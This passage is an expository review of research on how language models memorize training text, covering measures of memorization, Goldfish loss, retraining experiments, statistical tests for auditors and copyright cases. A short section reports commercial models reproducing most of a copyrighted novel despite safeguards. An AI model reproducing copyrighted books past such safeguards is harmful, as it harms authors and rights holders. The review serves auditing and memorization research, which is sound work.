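In the KTH experiment, by contrast, early and late insertions had almost the same final effect, because the early ones had a larger initial effect but lost more of it. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model's parameters, declined steadily to zero. The team's intermediate checkpoints show that insertions near the start had an initial effect of 0.0843, of which 21% remained at the end of training. Insertions near the end had an initial effect of 0.0217, of which 82% remained, so the final effect was about 0.018 in both cases. A different learning-rate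 schedule could change this balance, so the result doesn't show that models generally memorize early documents as well as late ones.

Developers can also change what the model learns from each copy. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary training, without such changes. They mixed Gutenberg passages of 8,192 tokens into 83 billion tokens of training data, with 500 passages at each of several copy counts up to 128. Given the first 50 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 passages with 128 copies and 46 of the 500 with 32 copies. A 1-billion-parameter model recited only one passage for as long as 7,000 tokens. Recall also dropped sharply when the prompt started further into the passage, so an auditor who tried only later excerpts could miss text that the model could recite from the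 beginning.

The developers of Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, inserted the same kind of passages up to 128 times but used a different training objective, called Goldfish loss. It leaves about 2% of tokens out of the loss calculation, using a hash of the preceding 50 tokens to select them (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). The loss therefore skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage, and the model never learns to predict them from that passage. When the model later tries to reproduce the passage, it has to guess about once every 50 tokens, and a wrong guess can make the rest of the output diverge from the original.

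This worked for nearly all the inserted passages. The researchers measured recall with Rouge-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the original, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the original. Unrelated Gutenberg texts score about 0.18. With 500-token prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.178 on passages with no inserted copies and 0.188 on those with 128.

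Apertus also trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many as the models in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, so dilution could explain some of the difference. Hernández-Cano and colleagues avoided this complication in a smaller experiment by training models on the same 83-billion-token mix with each objective. Goldfish loss kept recall low at every model size, and recall rose slightly only for the largest model at the highest copy counts.

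Repetition changed the generated text even though recall was low. When the 70-billion-parameter model always chose the most probable next token, its output fell into repetitive loops, but less so for passages that appeared more often in training. The share of distinct tokens in the output rose from 0.229 with no copies to 0.313 with 128. Repetition probably also raised the probability the model assigned to the passages, since about 98% of the tokens still counted in training, but the Apertus tests measured recitation and not likelihood.

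The exceptions were heavily represented texts. After setting aside tables, recipe lists and other repetitive material, the researchers found 22 passages among 10,672 with a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7. All came from canonical works, such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear many times elsewhere in Apertus's training data, so the model trained on far more copies of them than the researchers inserted.

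Small differences between those versions defeat Goldfish loss. The inserted Gutenberg text has a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so most 50-token windows contain at least two. If a web page breaks the lines elsewhere, the hashes will differ and Goldfish loss will hide different tokens. It hides about ten tokens in each version of a 500-token passage. If the selections are independent, two versions will have only about 0.2 hidden tokens in common on average, so a model that trains on both can usually learn the complete passage.

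## Why measures of memorization disagree about repeated text

Apertus could hardly recite the passages that its developers inserted 128 times, but whether it memorized them depends on the definition of memorization. In its own models, *Hubble* found significant memorization of book passages inserted only a few times when it measured loss, but not when it tested exact recitation.

Definitions of memorization disagree most about text with many copies. Suppose, for example, that a small model trains for dozens of epochs on 50 million passages. One licence header appears word for word in 5,000 of them, and other passages contain slightly edited versions. A long email signature with its own motto and directions to an office appears once. An auditor splits the header and the signature each into a 50-token prefix, *p*, and a 50-token suffix, *s*, then retrains the model with some of the copies removed.

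| Probability of the suffix, given its prefix | Licence header | Email signature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Trained without one copy | 0.95 | 1 in a billion |
| Trained without any exact copy | 0.90 | 1 in a billion |
| Trained without exact or edited copies | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

### Extraction and the fame of a text

Under **extractable memorization**, a model has memorized a training text if it outputs the text's suffix when given its prefix. In a common version, the model always chooses the most probable next token and must reproduce 32 tokens exactly after a 32-token prompt. A probabilistic version uses P(*s* | *p*), the probability that the model generates the whole suffix after the prefix.

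The model outputs the header's suffix on 95% of tries and the signature's on 2%, so the header ranks far higher. Exact-match results are also not fully reproducible. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorized by Pythia. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software caused the mismatch.

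A text can also have a high generation probability simply because it is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a text as extractable only if its probability exceeds what comparable unseen texts reach and the model is nearly certain to output it within a realistic number of tries. Under this definition, a model can memorize a passage that is not extractable. For Llama 3.1 70B on books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token suffix, or an average of about 29% per token, indicated memorization. No one could sample enough text to see the model output such a passage.

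One compression-based measure counts a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it. The licence's name might be enough to elicit the header, whereas the signature would probably need a much longer prompt. But Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to output a basketball player's statement from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended, so a short prompt isn't enough to show memorization. Another compression-based measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a text, which no algorithm can compute in general.

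Because extraction favours text with many copies, it also favours famous works. *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that OpenAI's models contained more information about books whose text was more common on the web, and suggested that a book's popularity might explain both. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports the most memorization for very popular books and very little for most others. In that study, Llama 3.1 70B memorized much more than any other model.

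*Memorization* (2025) helps separate the effect of a book's popularity from the effect of having copies of it in the training data. The study fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 examples, then measured how much of 32 books the model could reconstruct. Books with more reader ratings generally scored higher, and the top scores were 0.95 for *The Communist Manifesto*, 0.91 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 0.76 for *Romeo and Juliet*. Among books added after the training cutoff, popularity made no apparent difference.

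Together with the small effect of popularity in *Hubble*, this suggests that fame matters mostly because people copy famous texts. A high extraction rate for *Alice* is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained on any particular edition.

### Removing one copy or all of them

**Counterfactual memorization** is the difference that a document's presence makes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document *x* as

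mem(*x*) = E[M(A(S), *x*) given *x* in S] − E[M(A(S), *x*) given *x* not in S]

where S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's performance on *x*. E is the average over subsets and training runs.

If M is the natural logarithm of the suffix's probability, the header scores ln 0.95 − ln 0.95, or zero, and the signature scores ln 0.02 − ln 10⁻⁹, or 16.8. This reverses the extraction ranking. The signature's high score depends on the many training passes. In the KTH experiment, one inclusion had an average effect of about 0.02 nats per token, which would give a 50-token suffix a score of about 1.

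Zhang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each for 60 passes over a random quarter of about two million documents. Every document was in about 100 of the training sets and missing from the rest, so they could score all the documents without retraining for each one.

In this design, a text's score falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose 60 passes over one copy are enough for a model to learn a text. A model trained without a given document will still learn its text unless the random quarter of documents it trains on also omits every other copy. For a text with *k* copies, the chance that all the others are omitted is 0.75^(*k*−1). The score is therefore 75% of its single-copy value with two copies, 32% with five and 0.4% with 20.

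Among the roughly 38,000 documents in the RealNews corpus with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). Two articles about stock options, identical except for company names, dates and prices, scored only about 0.036, while an unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65.

But a low score isn't evidence of many copies. Wikipedia entries that introduce different unincorporated communities in Virginia with the same sentence also score low, because a model can learn the pattern from the other entries. Badly formatted texts score low too if the model can't learn them even when they are in its training data. Zhang and colleagues also plotted each text's average accuracy across models, which separates easy texts from unlearnable ones but not copied texts from predictable ones, since models predict both accurately whether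 or not they trained on the document.

Removing every copy of the header measures something different from removing one, and the result depends on what counts as a copy. If the auditor removes the 5,000 exact copies but leaves the edited ones, the header's score rises only from 0 to 0.05. Removing the edited copies as well raises it to 13.8. The signature's score stays at 16.8 because it has only one copy. A person who asks a developer to delete one file needs the score for removing one copy. To find out whether the model learned the header from any source, an auditor has to remove every version.

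Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, ran an experiment of this kind with GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters. They varied the training mix from 180 loosely similar versions of a sequence and no exact copies to 60 exact copies and no similar versions. The comparison models trained without the exact copies but kept the similar versions. The counterfactual score rose with the number of exact copies, the opposite of the RealNews pattern. Some of the increase may come from the loss of similar versions, because their number fell as the number of exact copies rose.

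Even removing every copy of a text from the training data doesn't always make repeated text rank as the most memorized. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter comparison called **contextual memorization**. Let L_in be a model's loss on a text after training with it, and L_out the lowest loss on that text the model reaches at any point when training without it.

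contextual score = (L_out − L_in) / L_out, if L_in is lower than L_out

The model has memorized the text only if it predicts the text better than it ever could after training only on other data. If the probabilities in the last row of the earlier table are the best the comparison model reaches, the header scores 0.996 and the signature 0.81. The signature had the larger absolute gain, but the header's loss fell by a larger proportion, so dividing by L_out changes the ranking.

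Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar, three of which occurred at different rates. For each of the three, they used a comparison model whose training data contained no copies of that string. With a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string counted as memorized after 6 epochs (passes over the data), the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. Contextual and counterfactual memorization began in the reverse order, with the rarest string first. The most frequent string shared more of its grammar rules with other strings, so the comparison model predicted it well without having seen it.

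The order was different in at least one other artificial language. A licence header is also common because people paste it, not because a grammar often generates it. The result should apply to the header only to the extent that other licences share its phrases.

Retraining a large model without each suspect text is too expensive, so Ghosh and colleagues also tried a substitute. They took 10,000 strings that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized and tested how well a similar-sized OLMo model, trained on a different corpus, could predict them. OLMo predicted 52% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and matched or beat Pythia on 39%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such strings are predictable from context and not specifically memorized.

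Agreement between the two models is convincing evidence that a list of consecutive dates is predictable from context, but much less so for a passage from the Book of Acts, which both models completed perfectly, or a Mozilla licence header, on which both reached 97%. Both training corpora very probably contain these texts, so the agreement doesn't show that they are predictable from context.

### Comparing a suffix after different prefixes

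Tiwari and colleagues propose **prior-aware memorization** as a cheaper test that needs no second model. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(*s* | *p*) = P(*s*) · P(*p* | *s*) / P(*p*)

The suffix may be probable because it is common everywhere, which makes P(*s*) high, or because it is closely tied to this prefix. They count a training sequence as memorized only if it meets two conditions:

P(*s* | *p*) > *m*

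P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*

They set *m* at 1% for four-token suffixes and 0.01% for 50-token suffixes. To estimate P(*s*), they put each of 5,000 random training passages in front of the suffix and average the suffix's probability. A name such as "United States of America" can follow many passages, so its ratio is low.

The licence header passes this test easily. Its suffix is probable only after its own prefix, so P(*s*) is about 0.95 times the share of random passages that contain that prefix. With 5,000 copies among 50 million passages, that share is one in 10,000, and the ratio is about 10,000. The signature's ratio is about 50 million. The number of copies affects the ratio, but both ratios are far higher than those of stock phrases. An auditor with 5,000 random passages also has only a 39% chance of drawing the header's prefix.

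The measure therefore removes phrases that fit many contexts, not passages with many copies. The published examples support this. Tiwari and colleagues note that high-scoring passages include boilerplate repeated word for word in many places, such as companies' terms and conditions. Novel-like prose with an easily predicted ending scores low.

This affects how to read their main result, which is that in the largest OPT and Llama models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label as memorized failed the prior-aware test. The share was highest when the suffix was a four-token name. The researchers also tested 1,000 sequences from a public data-extraction challenge, and about 40% of the extractable ones failed. Each of these sequences occurs only once in the Pile, so copies of the whole sequence can't explain the failures, but near-copies and other occurrences of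 the suffix after different prefixes can.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a model could produce the failing sequences without training on them specifically, but they didn't retrain OPT or Llama to check. One low-scoring example ends with "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", who worked on the Watergate case. A model can't work out that name from the rules of English, so it must have learned it from documents about Watergate. The low score means the name isn't tied to one prefix, but the model may still have memorized the phrase from many articles.

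The threshold *n* is another weakness. For each model, the researchers set it to the average ratio of a few stock sentences, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". Unless all the ratios are equal, at least one of these sentences must exceed the average and count as tied to its prefix. The method also sets no fixed false-positive rate. For four-token suffixes, the results stayed stable until *n* fell to less than half its original value. For 50-token suffixes, only 4 to 29 sequences counted as memorized at any threshold tried, so percentages for long text are based on few sequences.

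The main validation on natural text used 50 prefix-suffix pairs from Wikipedia articles, each with a name as its suffix. The researchers retrained GPT-2 without each pair and compared the counterfactual score with the logarithm of the prior-aware ratio. The correlation was 0.71, so one score accounts for about half the variation in the other. The retraining data still included the same name wherever it followed other words, so a common name tends to score low on both measures by design. The correlation is evidence that the ratio detects prefix-specific learning, but the validation didn't include licence headers or other long passages that always appear with the same wording.

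### Looking inside the model

Behavioural measures depend on the prompt and the comparison model, so some researchers look for signs of memorization in a model's weights and internal activity. An early framework, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), divided extractable text into three groups. Models *recite* highly duplicated text, *reconstruct* predictable templates and *recollect* text that was rare in training. Later work sets the boundary between reciting and recollecting at five copies. A model would recite the licence header, reconstruct a list of consecutive dates and, if it could output the signature, recollect it.

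These groups describe the text, and the model may not process them differently. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested this on Pythia by training image-recognition networks to sort passages using only the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The networks did poorly with the 2024 categories, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64.7% on the worst-classified one. The lowest score rose to 89.0% with three new categories: passages the model hadn't memorized, passages it could largely *guess* from the prefix, and passages it had to *recall*.

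Adding a category for highly duplicated text didn't improve the sorting. Dentan and colleagues report no meaningful difference in attention patterns between a random string and a software licence with 50 or 1,000 copies. Their method can therefore distinguish recall from one kind of predictability, in which much of the suffix repeats or continues a pattern in the prefix, but it can't show how many copies the model trained on.

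Eichin and colleagues did find a difference related to copy count when they examined training instead of the finished model. They simulated updates at saved Pythia checkpoints and measured self-alignment, which is how closely an update from a passage points in the direction that lowers the model's loss on that passage. A value of 1 means the two directions match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

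| Passages | Copies | Self-alignment later in training | Effect of other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | more than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | works against the passage |
| Memorized | up to 5 | about 0.25 | close to none |
| Not memorized | either | about 0.18 | close to none |

The model apparently needs repetition to retain the memorized passages with many copies, because training on other text keeps weakening what it has learned about them. Duplication alone doesn't produce this pattern, since unmemorized passages with many copies resembled the other unmemorized passages. Each group had only 32 passages. The measure distinguishes passages with many copies from those with few, but because the researchers removed code and internally repetitive text beforehand, nobody has tested whether it also distinguishes passages with many copies from merely predictable ones. A passage with few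 exact copies may also have had many near-copies.

Another approach uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss changes when the weights change in a given direction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, averaged this over about 20 million tokens. A direction that many inputs use has high average curvature, while one that matters for a single memorized passage looks nearly flat because it has little effect on other inputs. They removed the flatter directions from three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and measured how much of its original performance remained.

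| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3 to 16% |

This is a large separation between recitation and general reasoning, though the model's perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The loss of arithmetic ability suggests that flat directions hold narrowly used skills as well as memorized passages. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorizes sums or needs precise mechanisms to compute them.

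Frequency seems to matter in this experiment too. Accuracy barely changed for common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for less common ones, such as a company's chief executive. If the same applies to passages, a licence header with thousands of copies could behave more like shared knowledge than like a memorized passage. Recitation of historical quotations survived more often than recitation of web text (16.1% against 3.4%), but the quotations' fame may not explain the difference, because the model had to produce only eight tokens of each quotation, compared with 48 of each web passage. The researchers also removed near-identical suffixes from the web set and didn't compare passages by number of copies.

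Removing memorized text is harder when it reads like ordinary writing. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random tokens to the repeated stories. Disabling the neurons associated with the random tokens did little harm to the model. Disabling those associated with the repeated stories without random tokens damaged its general performance more, and one method also failed to remove much of the memorization.

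*Reason to Rote* (2025) likewise found that, in models trained on reasoning tasks where some of the training answers were wrong, the components used for general reasoning appeared to be a subset of those used for memorization. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) found that components able to start a recitation could also continue it, but some could only continue one. If recitation relies on general language machinery, an auditor can't expect to find a separate store of memorized text in an ordinary model.

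Ghosal and colleagues therefore build the separation into training. They give each sequence an identifier that activates its own set of neurons, called memorization sinks, whenever the sequence recurs. Because other sequences don't use that set, the sequence's details accumulate there, while the shared neurons learn what sequences have in common. Disabling the sinks after training closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, without harming performance on ordinary text.

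The method depends on giving repeated copies the same identifier, and tolerates errors in up to about 10% of them. A licence header is a difficult case because it sits at the top of thousands of files that otherwise differ. If each file has its own identifier, the header appears under all of them, so the shared neurons will probably learn it along with the rules of the programming language.

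## When verbatim output is evidence that a text was in training

A model that recites a licence header word for word has almost certainly trained on that wording, but may not have trained on the specific copy an auditor is asking about. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025) removed recited passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still recited many of those passages.

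### Passages that survive their own removal

Researchers trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it output the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained the model, and the new model still completed up to 40% of them.

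This result depends on what counts as a copy. Under the n-gram definition of membership, a text is a member if it shares a run of *n* consecutive tokens with a training document. With *n* set to 50, only an exact copy of a 50-token passage qualifies. If a web page contains the passage with only its 25th token changed, the longest run they share is 25 tokens, so the filter keeps the page and the model can learn the other 49 tokens from it. Setting *n* to 20 would remove this page but keep one with a token changed every 15 tokens.

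The model completed fewer passages as the filters became stricter. When Liu and colleagues deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the model still completed about 1% of the listed passages. The completed passages also shifted from famous quotations to predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals. The team searched the original data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen passages that the model still completed, and found some for each one. They found no passage that the model had produced without a near-copy or an obvious pattern to follow.

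Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-match experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), using a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens. They removed 1,000 memorized passages from the training data, and the model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the memorized documents were licences and other boilerplate. One was an Apache licence header with a 2013 copyright line, and another was a page from the genealogy site Ancestry inviting visitors to find "more Karri relatives". Deleting the 2013 header keeps the 2012 and 2014 versions, and Ancestry presumably has the same page for thousands of other surnames. Such variants probably explain much of the 74.4%, although Bordt and Pawelczyk don't report a search for them.

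Liu and colleagues then showed that a model can learn to reproduce a text verbatim from altered copies alone. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters that the models were very unlikely to have seen, made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, and fine-tuned models on those. In some versions, random tokens replaced half of the originals, at different positions each time. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete one of the original texts exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked in most cases, but training on short fragments surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. Near-copies similarly let models memorize text despite Goldfish loss, a training method meant to prevent memorization.

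### Near-copies as training exposure

Cooper and colleagues object that these experiments wrongly count some texts as non-members. They define a passage as a member if the training data contains any passage of the same length within a chosen distance of it, such as five token edits. By this definition, the 2013 licence header is a member because the training data contains the 2012 header. A model that completes the 2013 header has therefore memorized text it trained on, so the completion isn't a counterexample to the claim that extraction is evidence of training.

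The two groups largely agree on the facts, because Liu and colleagues found the near-copies themselves. They disagree about what to call the near-copies, which affects what an auditor can conclude. Under the broader definition, recitation can show that a model trained on certain wording or something very close to it, but not that it trained on a particular file. For a licence header with thousands of variants, the output could support only the weaker conclusion under either definition.

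The broader definition also misses some cases. Models learned a 50-token original from versions with half the tokens replaced, even though each version was about 25 edits away and the definition allows only five. This matters less in ordinary audits, since someone would have to create thousands of such versions on purpose.

Cooper and colleagues also require a comparison with matched controls before output counts as evidence of memorization. As an extreme example, they asked an OLMo 2 chat model to repeat Wikipedia passages included in the request. The model reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer ones. Someone who tested only the first group could mistake copying from the request for memorization.

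### Setting a threshold with unseen texts

Their **conformal test** turns this comparison into a decision rule. The auditor first fixes how to prompt the model and how to score its response, for example by the probability it gives to a passage's continuation. The auditor then scores the controls and the suspect passage in exactly the same way and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the suspect passage) / (1 + number of controls)

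Suppose the auditor has 99 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. The five highest control scores are 0.30, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Suspect passage's score | Controls scoring at least as high | p | Evidence of memorization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1% | yes |
| 0.06 | 2 | 3% | yes |
| 0.01 | 5 | 6% | no |

If the suspect passage were an unseen text chosen in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it would land in the top five 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties can only make the test more conservative.

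The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, p can't fall below 1%, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would require at least 999. The rate is also guaranteed only on average over the possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the actual rate would lie between about 0.03% and 0.21% for 95% of sets. The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so an auditor who tests 5,000 unseen passages with a 0.1% target should expect about five false claims. A passage that fails the test may still have been in the training data.

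Bad controls cause two errors. If they are less predictable than the suspect passage would be to a model that hadn't trained on it, the threshold is too low and the auditor makes too many false claims of memorization. If some controls contain training text, the threshold may be too high, which can hide real memorization but doesn't add false claims. In the example, a false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at the highest control score, 0.30. If that control turned out to be an old quotation and the auditor replaced it with a low-scoring unseen passage, the threshold would drop to 0.08.

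### Ten tokens and fifty tokens of Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it choose the most probable token at every step.

| Length of exact continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from the controls |
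|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the model reproduced controls at about 24% of the rate for training passages, so a study without controls would overstate memorization by roughly that much. For a single token, the comparison is nearly useless, because the model guessed correctly for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, which contained text from before the cutoff, so the true rate for controls is probably even lower.

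Longer continuations are rarer but much better evidence. Cooper and colleagues also scored each passage by its exact probability instead of a yes-or-no match. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation had to have a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token one needed only about 0.000009. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06% of training passages counted as memorized at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. Even the 50-token test therefore detected no memorization in about 97% of passages that the model had certainly trained on.

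Using newer articles as controls raises the same problem as with Pythia, where unseen older articles looked more like training data than new ones did. The 50-token result is probably safe, because the dates are closer here and few unseen articles of any age would lead a model to produce 50 exact tokens. The 10-token floor is more doubtful, because short phrases about events in 2022 may be more predictable than phrases about events in 2024, even if the particular article was not in training. If so, the real share of false positives is above 24%.

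The controls also contained more old text than their dates suggested. A manual check with help from an AI agent found that 12 of the 5,000 passages were contaminated. Removing them raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level, where the highest control score sets the threshold.

Requiring an exact match misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, added up the probabilities of close variants. At a fixed probability threshold of 0.1%, including these variants raised the share of Wikipedia sequences that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact continuation a probability of 14%, while the exact wording and two near-matches had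 a combined probability of 36%. An auditor who accepts near-matches must also accept them for the controls, which can raise the threshold.

### New novels as controls for old ones

Because a single book doesn't have thousands of similar books to serve as controls, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B by pairing each of four books in its training data with a newer book by the same author. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten.

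| Book in training | Control | Threshold | Share of the book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

*Sunrise on the Reaping* came out in 2025, but it quotes *The Hunger Games* and repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is widely reproduced online. The model was trained on these passages even though it never saw the book. A heavily memorized quotation can have a probability close to 1, so leaving even one in the control could put the threshold above nearly everything in *The Hunger Games*. The researchers therefore traced high-scoring passages to earlier sources, checked each one by hand, and removed the quotations before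 setting the threshold.

Quotations were not removed from the books in training, so the 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power* includes passages it quotes from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. These passages are a small part of the book, so the figure would barely change without them. But an auditor who wants to show that a model was trained on the book itself should exclude them.

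This comparison has no known false-positive rate. The passages overlap, so they aren't independent, and the threshold depends on the most predictable passage in one control book. Another book by the same author might contain a more predictable one. The results for the first three books hold up reasonably well at higher thresholds. At 100,000 times the original thresholds, the shares are still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but the comparison showed almost no sign of it.

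Most of this memorized text would never appear in ordinary use. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages that the model would probably output within 100,000 tries.

The Sherlock Holmes stories have no ideal control, because that would require new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle. New mysteries by other authors differ in period and style, and a modern Holmes story may borrow sentences from the originals. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other unseen mysteries, or English prose in general, and stating that the baseline is looser. If unseen Doyle stories would be more predictable than those substitutes, the threshold would be too low. This may not matter much for long passages. A 50-token passage with a probability of 0.5 is more than 20 orders of magnitude above the highest threshold in the table, which is too large a gap for a difference in style to explain. The mismatch matters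 more for short phrases and for passages just above the threshold.

### Famous books and obscure books

An earlier study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Half the books were a random sample from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and the researchers chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors suing Meta. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. It gives the share of each book covered by 50-token passages that the model would output at least 1% of the time, given the preceding text.

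| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels. An auditor who relied on output would conclude that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on *Harry Potter* and probably not on *Sandman Slim*, and that Pythia had trained on neither. Only the first conclusion is correct. Averages hide such differences between books, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers also got the model to output the whole of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity score of 0.992 (1 is a perfect match) after minor formatting changes.

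Commercial models can reproduce long works too, despite safeguards against it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025, measuring how much of a book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches. For *Harry Potter*, the highest figures were 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure can't show how much the model had memorized.

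Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so these figures don't describe books in general. Even so, most of their experiments on 11 books in copyright recovered 10% or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet output nearly all of two books in copyright and two in the public domain. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models fairly.

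### Which copy the model learned from

Matching output to a book doesn't establish that the book was the source. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet it could reproduce four short parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including the passages from the Bible and Obama's speech. The seven largest models in the open-weight study had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many websites quote.

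Copyright pages are an even weaker clue. When the researchers tested Llama models on a 2025 novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they could extract only the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Publishers reuse notices and addresses in many books, so an auditor should exclude such pages before counting matches.

To identify a particular edition or website, an auditor needs wording that other copies lack. If two sites carry the same quotation word for word, a model's output is equally likely whichever site it learned from, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and more output of the same quotation doesn't help. The Books3 copy of *Harry Potter* has British spellings such as "Mum". A model that reproduces them probably trained on a British text, but the spellings don't show whether that text was the Books3 file or another British copy. A scanning error found in only one file would be much better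 evidence, as would a random marker that a publisher had inserted.

The text that could identify a source is often the text that a model memorizes least. Llama 3.1 70B trained on the Books3 file of *1984*, which includes an editor's foreword and an appendix. It memorized the novel but not these additions, probably because the novel's text appears in many other places, while the additions appear in few. Its output is therefore overwhelming evidence that it trained on *1984* but almost no evidence that it trained on this file.

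### Memorized text in court

Copyright cases can depend on what a model reproduces, as well as on how its developer obtained and used the training data. In two US cases that authors brought against Anthropic (*Bartz*) and Meta (*Kadrey*), the courts found that training a language model can be fair use, an exception to copyright, within limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judgments noted that the plaintiffs hadn't presented compelling evidence that the models could output legally significant copies of their books. The result for *Sandman Slim* shows how hard it can be for an author to produce such evidence when a model trained on the book but barely memorized it.

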